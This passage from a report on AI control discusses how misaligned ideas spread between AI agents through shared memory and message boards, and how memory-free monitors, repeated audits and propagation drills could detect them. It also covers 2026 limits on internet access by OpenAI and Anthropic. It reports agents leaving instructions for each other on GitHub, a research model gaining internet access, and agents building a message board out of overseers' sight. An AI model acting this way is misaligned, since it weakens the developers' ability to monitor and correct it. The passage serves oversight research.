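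A monitor without access to the shared memory is less likely to have picked up the idea. But it may miss a harmful action if it needs the agent's memory to understand what is happening. It also takes more compute, because it can't reuse the computation the agent has already done. Using a different model as the monitor might help further, since models differ greatly in which ideas they accept, but that model could miss other problems.

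Auditors could repeat their tests while agents are in use. To detect a spreading idea, they would need to test agents with their actual memories loaded, because a fresh copy of the model would show only what it was like at release. This would mainly take up staff time, which is a particular problem when the same team has to examine the next model. In Redwood Research's judgement, which was not based on an experiment, repeated audits, help from the agents and a monitor without memory could remove much of the risk with little loss of capability.

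Developers could also run a live drill by releasing a harmless idea with distinctive wording among working agents, then recording which agents adopt it and how long staff take to notice. This would let a developer estimate the transmission rate in its own network and test the visibility argument directly. Removing the idea afterwards would test the reset procedure. Redwood Research proposed a different test, which is to build artificial memory stores that contain misaligned ideas and see whether a model spreads them.

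Such a drill would take up agents' time and put unwanted text into real memory files, from which it might reach training data. Its results would also apply only imperfectly to harmful ideas, because some models refuse those more readily and employees would be more likely to report them. Still, if a harmless idea reached hundreds of agents unnoticed, that would be strong evidence that people were not reading the channels closely enough.

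### Restrictions on internet access in autumn 2026

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic limited one kind of channel, the connection between models in training or testing and the open internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI can also stop a training or testing job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

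In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, describes a narrower restriction, in which Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations with internet access and uses real-time monitoring for the web-search tests that still need it. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic also suspended some of its higher-risk training environments.

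These restrictions make it harder for an idea on a public site to enter a model during training. They also make it harder for agents under test to leave public offers and instructions for each other, as one agent did on GitHub in July. They would not necessarily have stopped the message board at OpenAI, which agents built on an internal service. The restrictions also don't apply to agents that customers run, many of which need the internet for their work.

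The restrictions also make tests less informative. A developer that never tests a model on the live internet learns less about how it behaves there, and the model may more easily recognise an artificial copy of the web as a test. Real-time monitoring avoids some of this loss, but only if the monitor recognises a problem quickly enough for someone to stop the agent.

OpenAI's ability to halt jobs quickly could help against an idea that is already spreading. On the main message board, agents initially wrote about four messages every 35 seconds. If staff had sent the halt order to every job at the same time, the agents would have had little time to pass anything on. Staff would still have had to notice the board first, and to clear whatever the agents had stored before restarting them.
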